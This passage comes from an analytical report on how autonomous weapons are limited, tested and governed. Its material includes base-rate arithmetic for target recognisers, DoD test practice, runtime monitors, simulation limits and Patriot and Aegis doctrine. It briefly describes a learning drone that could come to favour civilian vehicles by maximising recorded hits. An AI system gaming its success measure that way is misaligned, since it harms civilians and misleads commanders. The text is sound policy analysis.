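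The military reason for the attack can also disappear. The enemy unit may surrender or leave, or friendly troops may advance into the area, and a weapon with no radio link will not receive that information.

### Several machines at once

Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions within a system or between systems can create feedback loops and other unintended effects, perhaps more often with machine learning.

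Suppose two drones watch the same object and share their estimates. From its own camera, each drone estimates a 60% chance that the object is a rocket launcher, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the two observations are independent and the drones started at even odds, combining them gives odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Now suppose each drone treats every message from the other as a new observation.

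1. Drone A sends 60%. Drone B combines it with its own 60% and gets 69%, which is correct.
2. Drone B sends back 69%. Drone A multiplies those odds by its own 1.5 and gets about 77%, although part of the 69% was its own estimate coming back.
3. Each further message multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. After the seventh, the estimate is about 96%.

Neither camera has taken another image of the object. If the weapons are permitted to fire at 95% confidence, they will fire on evidence that supports only 69%. Testing either drone alone would not reveal this problem.

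Engineers know about this problem and can prevent it by recording where each piece of evidence came from. It is harder to find every such problem before an operation. Ten types of machine form 45 pairs, and an update to one type changes nine of them, before anyone considers groups of three. (Encounters with a rival state's machines are harder still, since nobody can test the two sides together beforehand.)

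### One recogniser in the desert and in a town

As with Patriot in a war with few missiles, the proportion of alarms that are correct can fall sharply even if the recogniser performs identically in the desert and the town. Suppose it raises an alarm for 95% of military vehicles and, by mistake, for 2% of civilian ones. If half the vehicles in the desert are military, but only one in a hundred in the town, then about 98% of alarms are correct in the desert and about 32% in the town.

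| | Open desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles seen | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Military vehicles | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (95% of military) | 4,750 | 95 |
| False alarms (2% of civilian) | 100 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 97.9% | 32.4% |

In general, if t is the share of vehicles that are true targets, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

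td / (td + (1 − t)f)

In the town, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 32.4%. A weapon that attacked on every alarm would be right 49 times out of 50 in the desert but only about one time in three in the town.

The problem is not visible in overall accuracy, the usual summary figure. The recogniser labels 96.5% of all vehicles correctly in the desert and 98.0% in the town. The town's figure is higher because nearly all the vehicles there are civilian, and the recogniser labels most of those correctly. An official who compared only these two figures would think the weapon was slightly better suited to the town.

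To match the desert's 97.9%, the recogniser could make only two false alarms among the town's 9,900 civilian vehicles, down from 198. By the rule for test length given earlier, testers would have to run it on nearly 15,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm to show a rate that low with 95% confidence.

In practice the recogniser would probably get worse as well, since a town is a different scene. If detection fell to 80% and false alarms rose to 6%, there would be 80 correct alarms and 594 false ones, so only 12% of alarms would be correct. An enemy who knew nothing about the software could cause much of this by driving his vehicles into the town.

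### What limits on area, time and targets can restore

The ICRC proposes constraints on the task, the targets, the environment, the time and the area of operation. Each has a technical reason.

Limiting the settings in which the weapon is used keeps its operating conditions close to those in the data engineers used to train and test it. If they had only desert pictures, keeping the weapon in the desert is much easier than building a recogniser that works everywhere. Limiting the area lets the commander examine one place and estimate what share of the objects there are true targets, an estimate the recogniser can't make.

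A time limit leaves less time for that estimate to become outdated. In the earlier example, with two civilian vehicles an hour, a ten-minute limit left a 72% chance that the area was still empty. If a smaller area cuts the traffic to one vehicle every two hours, the chance rises to 92%.

Limiting the types of target a weapon may attack leaves fewer harmless objects that it could mistake for one. Suppose the weapon in the town may attack only rocket launchers raised to fire, that 20 of the 100 military vehicles are in that position, and that only 0.05% of everything else looks similar. At the same 95% detection rate, the weapon raises 19 correct alarms and about five false ones, so about 79% are correct, up from 32%. However, it ignores the other 80 military vehicles.

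Some limits can also apply to what the sensor sees. The viewing angle is always known, so Shaya suggests that software compare it with the nearest angle in the reference library and send the picture to an analyst when the gap is large.

The predictability of existing weapons seems to depend heavily on such limits. In 2019 the ICRC found that most autonomous weapons defended ships or bases against incoming projectiles, attacked only objects, operated away from populated areas, and were in autonomous mode only for limited periods. Few harmless objects approach a warship at missile speed. A good record under those conditions is weak evidence of how a weapon would behave while roaming over a town.

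Limits have gaps of their own. An area limit fails if jamming leaves the weapon with a wrong position, and no limit corrects a mistake about an object inside the area. Civilians can enter it without knowing that it exists. The ICRC, which campaigns for international restrictions, doubts that these weapons could be used lawfully except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, are more willing to see states field them, but gradually and in clearly defined operating envelopes. (How such limits become orders that a commander can use is a matter for doctrine.)

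### Does a commander need to foresee every movement?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a commander needs to foresee a weapon's effects only within limits, without predicting its every movement. Commanders already use artillery and send soldiers into combat without knowing exactly where each shell will land or what each soldier will do.

The reply is right about operational predictability. If a munition will strike only air-defence radars, in one valley, in the next twenty minutes, the commander doesn't need to know which radar it will hit. He or she can decide whether hitting the worst of the possible targets would be acceptable.

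It is much weaker on technical predictability, because the bounds have to hold in use. The spread of artillery shells comes from the barrel, the propellant and the wind, and is much the same over a desert and a town once the gunner has allowed for the conditions. A recogniser's error rate may not hold from one setting to another, as the radar experiments showed. "At most 2% false alarms" is therefore a less reliable bound than "nothing beyond three kilometres", which a simple separate device can enforce whatever the recogniser does.

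An autonomous weapon's mistakes can be harder to anticipate than a soldier's. A machine might misread a map as a soldier does, though it won't panic, get tired or take revenge. But an officer has lived among people and can guess where soldiers are likely to go wrong, whereas image-recognition systems, as the ICRC points out, don't understand meaning or context and so make mistakes that no human would. A soldier who is puzzled by what he sees can stop and ask, but a recognition system does so only if its designers built that in. Copies of a program also share the same faults, unlike soldiers, who differ from one another.

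This doesn't prove that soldiers do less harm. In a task where people often err under pressure, such as judging within seconds whether an aircraft is attacking, a well-tested machine inside its operating envelope might do better. Settling this would require comparing both in the same setting, and no such public comparison seems to exist for weapons. Until then, human unpredictability is a reason to measure how the machine performs, and it doesn't justify exempting the machine from measurement.

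### Weapons that keep learning, and general-purpose models

Most weapons that use machine learning probably run software that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. A weapon that keeps learning in the field, however, no longer runs the software that passed the tests. If fifty drones learn from different experiences, they may come to behave slightly differently from one another. An enemy can also influence what they learn by controlling what they see. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement addressed to governments, calls the deployment of systems that can alter their own programming "foolhardy".

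A fair argument for letting a recogniser keep learning in use is that it might adjust to the enemy's latest trick, which a frozen one can't do. Militaries can get much of this benefit by collecting field data, retraining at home and testing the new version before sending it out. That is slower, but it gives people a chance to notice what went wrong. Seraphin and Miles, in *Toward a Balanced Approach*, also stress the measure of success that a learning system optimises. If a drone's software learns to maximise recorded hits, for example, it may come to favour parked vehicles, which are easy to hit and more often civilian.

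Limited evidence from radar suggests that general-purpose models may not solve distribution shift, even though developers train them on very large and varied collections of data before adapting them to particular tasks. SARATR-X, a model trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8% in Shaya's new scenes, against 22.8% for a network first trained on ordinary photographs. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and the other network at 16.5%, so the ranking is uncertain, but both models scored low in both studies. In tests on familiar scenes with the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X did four to six points better than the other network, which suggests that it relied more on the background. SARATR-X is far smaller than the largest general-purpose models of 2026, which could do much better or fail in different ways.

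Those larger models may also detect useful context, such as the markings on an ambulance, that a narrow recogniser would miss. But testers often don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure that a test scene is new to the model. If operators give instructions in ordinary language, a small change of wording may change the result, so testers have to test different wordings too. Operators can also ask for tasks that nobody tested, so the weapon's operating envelope has to specify which requests they may make, as well as where and when they may use it.

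## How are these weapons tested, and what can the tests miss?

Testers can run a weapon's software through millions of simplified situations, or take the whole weapon to sea for a few dozen realistic ones. The simplified tests cover many more conditions but leave out much of the real world. A good programme uses each kind of test to correct the other, but it still leaves gaps because people design every test around what they expect the weapon to encounter.

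Two US Department of Defense documents describe the practice in detail. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises the people who test a system while engineers are still building it. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for the independent operational trials that follow. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing of weapons with such software, but the manual gives testers no agreed procedure for it. The *Director's Introduction* to the 2024 report from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) describes the manual as an "initial starting point". The guidebook and the manual both build on the 2023 directive, so the update to it that the White House ordered may oblige the Pentagon to revise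 them.

### One gun, from requirement to fleet

The boat-hunting gun from the earlier examples uses a camera and machine-learning software to find and sink hostile boats. It may fire only within three kilometres of its ship, and only for twenty minutes after a sailor activates it.

Testing starts with the requirements. A requirement that a gun "engage hostile boats reliably" is too vague to test. The Department of Defense wants testers to help define which decisions the weapon will make, what information it needs to make them, and how and in what conditions to judge them. A testable requirement might be that, in daylight and moderate seas, the gun must correctly classify an approaching boat as an attack boat or not within four seconds. But if the requirement treats high speed as proof of hostility, the gun can pass every test and still sink a smuggler's boat that isn't attacking. Patriot's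 criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too broad.

Engineers then test the recogniser and its camera apart from the rest of the system. They also run the software on the computer that the ship will carry, since a correct answer that takes six seconds is useless if the limit is four. Developers often compress a learned model to fit a small computer, which can change its answers, so engineers need to test the compressed version.

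For the later evaluation, the Department of Defense requires testers to withhold a set of data from the developers. Suppose developers build 50 versions of the recogniser, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and try them all on the same 400 images. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best score will be about 97.4%. The developers will think accuracy has risen by more than two percentage points, but testing on new images would show that it is still about 95%. The withheld data must also include examples unlike those in training. However, testers are to base these examples on existing scenarios, such as those in defence plans, so the data may omit situations the planners did not foresee.

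Next, the software controls a simulated gun on a simulated sea. Live trials can begin with a stand-in for the weapon, perhaps a harbour launch carrying the camera and software but no gun. For aircraft, the Pentagon's guidebook suggests moving from simulation to a small drone and then to a modified fighter. Later, the real gun fires at remote-controlled boats on a range. Testers can add simulated boats to the weapon's sensor data, so that five real boats and 35 simulated ones form an attack by forty. The Pentagon calls such mixtures live, virtual and constructive testing.

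In operational trials, a separate organisation tests the gun with ordinary sailors and a team playing the enemy. Under the manual, the testers must examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can react in time. DOT&E says that realistic conditions routinely reveal new weaknesses and ways to fail. It also concludes that dedicated operational tests alone can't deal with the complexity of software and AI, so evaluators must also use evidence from earlier stages. Using earlier evidence makes sense, but some of it comes from companies that want the weapon to pass.

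Testers go back and forth between these stages. Suppose that in simulation the gun recognises nearly every boat at one kilometre in haze and almost none at three. Testers would probably learn little from live trials at either distance. They would learn more at about two kilometres, where small errors in the simulation matter most. If the live results differ from the simulated ones, engineers correct the simulator and run the large batch again.

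### Choosing the conditions

According to an estimate in the Pentagon's guidebook, an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions. In a designed experiment, testers try a small number of these combinations, chosen to let them separate the effects of the different conditions.

Suppose the navy wants to know how darkness, rough seas and haze affect the recogniser. There are eight combinations, but it tries only four, with many boats in each:

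| Trial | Light | Sea | Air | Boats recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Calm | Clear | 98% |
| 2 | Day | Rough | Hazy | 94% |
| 3 | Night | Calm | Hazy | 88% |
| 4 | Night | Rough | Clear | 92% |

The two day trials average 96% and the two night trials 90%, so darkness seems to lower the average by six percentage points. Haze seems to lower it by four points, and rough seas seem to have no effect. Each comparison uses all four trials. Changing one condition at a time from a calm, clear day would also take four trials, but each comparison would use only two of them.

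Running only four of the eight trials is enough if the effects of waves, haze and darkness add up. On that assumption, the recogniser should score 88% on a rough, hazy night, a combination nobody tested. If spray and haze together hide a boat in the dark, the true figure could be 40%. Even the finding about rough seas is uncertain, because an interaction between darkness and haze may cancel a real effect of the waves. The navy could settle both questions by running the other four trials.

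Seven conditions with two settings each give 128 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen trials can include every combination of settings for any three conditions. But any five conditions have 32 combinations, so sixteen trials leave out at least half of them and can easily miss a failure that occurs only when five conditions have particular settings.

### Looking for failures

Adversarial testing looks for the situations in which a weapon performs worst. Testers might start with a simulated attack boat that the gun recognises, then change its paint, add a canopy or alter its course. They keep any change that lowers the recogniser's confidence and repeat the process until it fails to identify the boat. Then they reproduce the disguise on a real boat and test it at sea. They can also corrupt the training data, cut a sensor's power or feed the software impossible values.

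Any weakness this search finds is real, at least in the simulator, but an enemy may still find one that the search missed. Because testers were looking for failures, they can't treat the share of failures as the failure rate in normal use. They also shouldn't average these results with those from ordinary trials, because the average wouldn't accurately describe either set.

When the gun misses a boat, the testers need to know why. They can find out by recording the software's internal decisions, which the Pentagon calls "cognitive instrumentation". The record might show that the camera never picked up the boat, that the recogniser labelled it a fishing boat, or that the label was correct but the firing software rejected the shot. Each fault needs a different repair. The record can also show that a success was luck, for example that the gun correctly held fire only because its camera had frozen.

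The Department of Defense warns that such records may not explain what a learned component is doing. It gives the example of a vehicle that stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. If the only red object on the test track is a stop sign, the vehicle passes every time, and its log correctly shows that it decided to stop. Testers would find the fault only if they put another red object beside the road.

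### Proof and a simple monitor

Formal proof can cover every case, but only for precisely described software. One method, model checking, represents a program as a set of states and has a computer search them for any that break a rule. A program that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. With sixty conditions there are about 10^18, so engineers need methods that can rule out whole groups of combinations at once. They can prove that a program never permits firing after twenty minutes, but they can't prove that it never fires at a ferry, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of how a ferry looks to a camera.

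Runtime assurance uses a simple program to monitor a complicated one. In the earlier example, the simple program blocked firing outside the approved area. On the gun, the monitor would also check the state of the sensors. It would block the shot, turn the barrel in a safe direction and alert the sailor.

The Pentagon's guidebook allows weaker evidence about a weapon's complicated software if the weapon also carries a monitor that testers have validated. That is reasonable for failures the monitor can detect, but not for mistakes about which boats are hostile.

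Engineers also have to choose the limits and the fallback. A cautious limit will sometimes block a shot at a real attacker. A fallback of holding fire protects a fishing boat but may leave the ship undefended. A drone can't stop in mid-flight, so engineers have to give its monitor a safe place to send it.

### An assurance case for "not outside the area"

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is fit for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, attaches evidence to each, and records the assumptions and the best objections. For example, the claim that the gun will not engage outside its assigned area rests partly on the navy setting the monitor's limit at 2,900 metres to leave a margin.

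| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The gun will not open fire on anything more than 3,000 m from the ship | The three claims below | "Engage" refers to the target, not to where stray rounds land |
| The monitor blocks firing when the measured distance is over 2,900 m | Formal proof | The ship carries the same program that engineers proved |
| When the gun fires, the target is never more than 100 m farther away than measured | In 2,000 live measurements, the largest error was 40 m; a boat fleeing at 25 m/s adds 12.5 m during a half-second delay | The sensor works as well in combat as in the trials |
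| The gun cannot fire without the monitor's permission | Wiring inspection; tests with deliberate faults | Nobody bypasses the monitor during repairs |

The arithmetic works, since 40 + 12.5 is well under 100, but the evidence doesn't justify the word "never". If the measurements were independent, 2,000 without a dangerous error would give 95% confidence only that such errors occur less than about once in 670 measurements. Supporting a stronger claim would require another argument, perhaps from the physics of the sensor. The proof in the second row doesn't help, because the monitor would be correctly applying its rule to a wrong distance.

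An enemy might send false radar echoes to make a distant boat seem close. The navy could guard against this by adding a laser rangefinder and preventing the gun from firing unless the radar and laser distances agree. But the laser may not work in fog. If it doesn't, the gun can't fire in fog either, and the operating envelope has to exclude fog.

The assumption in the top row also matters because a round that misses a boat at 2,900 metres may hit a ferry farther out. People outside the area can be in danger even if the main claim is true, so the navy needs a separate case about where rounds land.

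The main advantage of an assurance case over a pile of test reports is that it gives critics something specific to challenge. Its main weakness is that the gun's supporters may write it, and a neat diagram can make a poor assumption look sound. The Pentagon's guidebook acknowledges that it is difficult to judge overall confidence in such a case, especially where it depends on subjective judgements.

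### Certifying one task at a time

A navy can use task-based certification, in which testers approve the gun for particular jobs instead of everything it might do, much as hospitals let junior doctors do more as they gain experience. The navy might first let the gun track boats and warn the crew, then let it fire at uncrewed boats in open water by day, and consider crowded water only after more trials. Where a sailor already does the job, the sailor's results on the same test could help set the pass mark.

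*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 ethics paper, supports this gradual approach because it lets forces use some functions while testing of the riskier ones continues. The approach works best if the weapon itself can enforce the boundaries between tasks, because a crew under attack may ignore a limit that exists only in a manual. Certifying each task separately can also miss faults that occur when the gun switches between tasks, for example from tracking one boat to firing at another.

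### AI pilots in a modified fighter

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, shows how quickly a test programme can move from simulation to flight. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated contest in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot five fights to none. The AI had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides.

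In December 2022 AI software flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours. DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but said there were some differences from the simulated results. DARPA said that by September 2023 the team had completed 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to switch the AI off. DARPA said they never had to do so during the dogfights, but it did not disclose who won.

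The flights are good evidence that engineers can put learned software in a fast jet, find where the simulation was wrong and correct it within days or weeks, but they are weak evidence that the software is reliable. Even if all 21 flights had been free of dangerous behaviour, we could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of such flights would go wrong. That figure is optimistic because the software kept changing. The aircraft also fired no real weapons, so the trials reveal little about whether an AI can choose lawful targets.

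In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while AI software flew it. The Air Force also began modifying ordinary F-16s to test autonomy, and in 2025 it started flying prototypes of uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany its fighters. The 2024 manual would not cover AI pilots trained by reinforcement learning, as some of DARPA's were, if an operational weapon used them.

### Can simulation supply the missing trials?

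Demonstrating a low failure rate requires a huge number of trials, which makes simulation an obvious choice. The Pentagon's guidebook describes simulations that examine trillions of scenarios. But some decision software runs properly only in real time, so a million ten-minute encounters would take one computer 19 years. A thousand computers would take a week, which is still much faster than testing at sea.

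Simulation is also the only safe way to test some situations, such as forty crewed boats heading towards a live gun. It also helps when no open-air range can reproduce the conditions. The F-35 fighter's testers needed to fly against enemy air defences too dense to reproduce on a range, and DOT&E credits a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment with making an adequate test possible.

Running more simulations doesn't correct an error in the simulator. Suppose low sun on a wet hull occurs in one encounter in 200 and makes the gun fire wrongly half the time, but nobody put it in the simulator. The gun then fires wrongly in at least 1 in 400 real encounters. A million simulated encounters might show no wrong firings, and a billion would be no better, whereas 300 live encounters would have about a 53% chance of producing at least one.

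Live trials therefore limit how much the simulated ones can prove. If a gun fires wrongly at sea, either the simulator would have shown the same mistake or the simulator and the sea disagree, so:

rate at sea ≤ rate in simulation + rate of disagreement

Suppose the gun makes no mistakes in the simulator, and the simulator agrees with all 300 live encounters. The navy can then say with 95% confidence that the simulator disagrees with live encounters less than about 1% of the time. It can therefore show only that the gun's error rate at sea is below about 1%, however many simulated encounters it runs. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 this way, it would have to check the simulator against about 30,000 live encounters, the number it hoped to avoid.

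Engineers understand the physics of a shell's flight well enough to check a simulation of it with fairly few shots. They know much less about which details of a picture a learned recogniser relies on, so small errors in simulated glare or spray may affect it in unexpected ways. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes simulated data as problematic for high-risk weapons and favours data from actual conditions.

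Testers also have to compare more than averages. A simulator and the live trials might both show the gun overestimating distance by five metres on average, but with a standard deviation of one metre in the simulator and four at sea. If the errors follow a bell curve, an error above ten metres would occur about once in 3.5 million measurements in the simulator and about once in nine at sea.

The Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing, which seems right. Simulation is very good at finding failures and helping testers choose which live trials to run. But it can't show on its own that failures will be rare in the real world, because its designers may have modeled that world badly.

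### What survives a software update

Regression testing means rerunning old tests on a new version to check that everything that used to work still does. How much regression testing an update needs depends on what the engineers changed.

| Change to the gun | Evidence that mostly survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the sailor's screen | Trials of the recogniser, monitor and gun | Display tests with sailors |
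| Retrained recogniser | Proof of the monitor; wiring tests | Recogniser tests, simulations and a sample of live trials |
| New camera | Proof of the monitor; wiring tests | Tests of camera and recogniser together, the simulator's picture of the sea, and live trials |
| New mode that tracks two boats at once | Tests of unchanged components | Trials of the new mode and of switching into and out of it |

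Under Directive 3000.09, a change in how a weapon moves between modes may require a new operational test of the whole system. Retraining also calls for caution because, as the Department of Defense notes, the same training data can produce different models on different runs. Even a recogniser retrained on identical pictures is therefore new software.

Engineers can keep more of the old evidence by isolating the critical code, so that a new screen can't interfere with the firing monitor. They have to test that isolation and correctly identify which code is critical.

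An overall score can hide new errors introduced by an update. Suppose the old recogniser mislabels 100 of 5,000 recorded boats and the new one mislabels 75. The new version may have corrected 65 of the old errors and made 40 new ones. If most of the new errors are ferries labelled as attack boats, the navy would be better off with the old version. Testers therefore need to compare the versions boat by boat. They also need to add new recordings, or developers will gradually tune the software to the old ones.

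### Watching for change after fielding

Sometimes people find a new use for a weapon whose software hasn't changed. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to hit buildings and other fixed targets, which aircrews worked out how to use against moving vehicles. People can adjust their technique as they learn a new use, but an autonomous weapon may need new software, and somebody has to test whether it can do the new job.

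Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger more testing of a fielded system, and testers must help detect changes in its data quickly. Suppose the boat-hunting gun marked 4% of boats "uncertain" in its trials. At 1,000 boats a week, the navy should expect about 40 to be marked uncertain. If boats arrive independently, chance alone would push the count above 60 only about one week in a thousand. If the ship moves to a strait and the count reaches 90, something has changed, perhaps the boats, the weather or the amount of dirt on the lens.

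This alarm misses the worst case, in which the recogniser is confident and wrong. To catch those errors, the navy needs to know what the boats really were. Most ferries broadcast their identity by radio, so the crew could run the recogniser with the gun switched off and compare its labels with the broadcasts. That would produce thousands of checks, though they would mostly test for false alarms, because attack boats don't broadcast their identity.

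The Department of Defense also wants testers to support ways of disengaging a fielded system, or returning it to an earlier version, if its performance becomes a problem. Reverting is quick, but it restores any fault the update was meant to fix. It is better to agree before fielding on what would prompt action and what that action would be, because a captain who has come to depend on the gun will find it hard to switch it off based on a statistic.

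## What must doctrine settle, and what must operators be taught?

A captain under attack has no time to read a test report, so somebody has to turn its findings into instructions beforehand. Those instructions are doctrine, the official guidance on how forces use a capability, along with the tactics, techniques and procedures that make it specific. For an autonomous weapon, they have to settle who may activate it, in which mode, where and for how long, against which targets, with which friendly forces nearby, and when the crew must stop it. (American officials have to check that adequate doctrine and training exist before they approve fielding.)

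If trials show that the boat-hunting gun recognises 97% of boats in haze at one kilometre, 80% at two and almost none at three, the doctrine writers have to set a maximum range for firing in haze, perhaps 1,200 metres. They also have to define haze so that a sailor can judge it from the deck, for example as conditions in which a marker buoy two kilometres away can't be seen. If the maximum range is too long, the gun can fire when it can't tell boats apart, but a limit that is too short will tempt a frightened crew to ignore it.

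### Free, tight and hold

Air-defence forces use three orders, called weapons control statuses, to set how sure a crew must be before firing. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

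In a hypothetical case, 100 aircraft approach a base. Ninety are friendly and answer the IFF query, six are friendly but have broken transponders, and four are hostile, of which the crew can positively identify three. Weapons free lets the crew fire at ten aircraft, six of them friendly. Weapons tight lets them fire only at the three identified as hostile, and the fourth attacker gets through. A commander can reasonably choose weapons free when almost no friendly aircraft are flying and weapons tight when many are returning to base.

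Weapons control statuses can't correct a wrong identification. Hawley (2017) notes in *Patriot Wars* that the rules permitted the 2003 shot at the British Tornado as self-defence because Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The shot would have been allowed even under weapons hold.

The orders "free" and "tight" differ only in how they treat unknown objects, and learned software can remove that difference. If a recogniser always gives an object one of its known labels, as the radar network in Shaya's experiments did, it never labels anything unknown, and "tight" has the same effect as "free". Engineers therefore have to build in an "unknown" answer, and testers have to check that the software gives it when it should.

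### The rules a crew loads into Aegis

On Aegis ships, the crew write some of the rules into the computer before they deploy. The Navy calls each one a "doctrine statement". Montgomery describes them as if-then rules about a radar track's properties, such as its position, course, speed and IFF reply. According to Montgomery, the crew should rewrite them when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

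*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from a Georgetown University research centre, describes what the rules can make the system do. Some rules only label tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile. A setting called Auto SM identifies threatening tracks and alerts the crew, who must fire the missile themselves. Under Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that meets the set conditions unless a sailor stops it. The Navy normally keeps a person in the sequence, and a physical key switch can disable the launchers whatever the software does.

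Sensible rules can combine badly. Suppose a crew load these two:

- If a track gives no IFF reply, is closing on the ship and flies faster than 200 metres a second, label it hostile.
- If a hostile track comes within 20 kilometres and below 500 metres, fire.

Together, these statements would make the system shoot down a friendly jet that returned low and fast with a broken transponder. The crew could exempt a return corridor, but that would also exempt an enemy missile flying along it. Montgomery's interviews with Aegis operators suggest that this is a real difficulty. The operators distrusted the automatic modes partly because they didn't fully understand how the statements interact. That is a good reason to test each new set of statements against recorded traffic before anyone activates it.

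Patriot crews had less to adjust. The system's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, according to Hawley, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. Its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to mistake for targets. Early studies found the mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the mode. But the Army regarded the 1991 Gulf War as a triumph for automatic engagement, and by 2002, as Kahn and colleagues report, official guidance made it the default. The doctrine had moved away from the test evidence because of one war, in which Patriot was used against targets other than aircraft.

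### An employment order, line by line

Here is an invented order for the radar-hunting munition described earlier. The findings on the right are invented too.

| Subject | Order | Known limit of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Only the brigade commander may order a launch | Only brigade headquarters has current reports of civil and friendly radars; the munition has none |
| Mode | Autonomous search, with an operator watching | A dive lasts 20 seconds, and operators in trials took 12 to notice a wrong one and abort |
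| Area | The marked valley, less a 500-metre strip inside its edge | After 50 km without satellite navigation, its position may be wrong by 500 metres |
| Period | 20 minutes from arrival, then crash on the dry lake bed | Civil radars with a similar signal appear in the valley about once every five hours |
| Targets | Two listed types of air-defence radar | Trials covered no others |
| Friendly forces | Units within 15 km keep similar radars off until brigade reports the munition down | It recognises a type of signal but can't tell whose radar is sending it |
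| Lost link | After ten seconds without a signal, it breaks off and crashes on the lake bed | Nobody can recall it without the link |
| Stop | Abort if it turns towards an unlisted signal; no more launches until engineers have read its record | Every copy has the same software, so the next one may do the same |

Writing the reason beside each line helps anyone who wants to change that line. If civil radars arrive at random, the chance that none appears during the 20 minutes is about 94%. Over the munition's full three hours of fuel, the chance falls to 55%. A commander who wanted to use all three hours would see this and could ask for fresh reconnaissance or accept the risk knowingly.

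The munition's software can enforce the order's area, period and lost-link rule, but the order also depends on people. The munition will attack a friendly radar if a tired crew forgets to switch it off, so the order needs a radio check before launch that friendly radars are off.

Failures will still occur inside the limits. The munition struck the right emitter in 99 of 100 trials, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could be as high as 4.7%. The commander should hear that it might fail as often as about one time in twenty, along with the 99% success rate.

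American forces have rejected a weapon because they could not limit it well enough. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from a Washington think tank, describes LOCAAS, a small munition meant to hunt missile launchers across an area of 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the area or the flight time grew. A radio link would have helped, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to attack.

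### The work that automation leaves to people

An order like this works only if the operator can recognise a wrong dive and stop it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation makes such operators hard to produce. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations, but her argument fits weapons closely.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be difficult. The operator must watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Taking over requires practised skill, which an operator can't maintain just by watching, and an understanding of what has been happening. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that understanding. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act without it.

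Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, a person can't check each decision as it happens, a job Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

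She admits that her remedies have limits. Simulators can teach fast reactions, but they can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so instructors have to teach general ways of working out what is wrong. She observes that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She concludes that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

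The problem can affect even highly trained people, such as airline pilots. In 2009 ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft while the computer was warning them. Kahn and colleagues attribute the crash to both human error and a confusing flurry of alerts, and report concern that protective automation had eroded pilots' skills.

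### Why Patriot crews were poorly prepared

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 1992 he warned in a paper that the Army would get into trouble if it relied on the automatic mode. In 2004 a general asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley told his director that the 2003 shootdowns had not surprised him.

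After the 1991 war, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Training focused on certifying soldiers for the crew rota. Instructors judged them on set drills, which the Army's own inquiry later criticised for replacing critical thinking. A soldier could pass by performing the steps in the right order without ever facing a case in which the computer was wrong. Hawley compares the resulting crews to the software, since both were brittle in unusual situations.

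A new procedure also helped to cause the second shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. An order to bring the launchers to "ready" then let the computer fire. In Hawley's view, the officer who gave the order either did not know that the batteries below him were still in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do. Such a procedure is hard to rely on as a safeguard unless crews have rehearsed it.

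The Air Force then took away Patriot units' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. That prevented another accident of the same kind, but warnings of ballistic missiles were often too short for units to ask permission, and it was lucky that no more missiles came.

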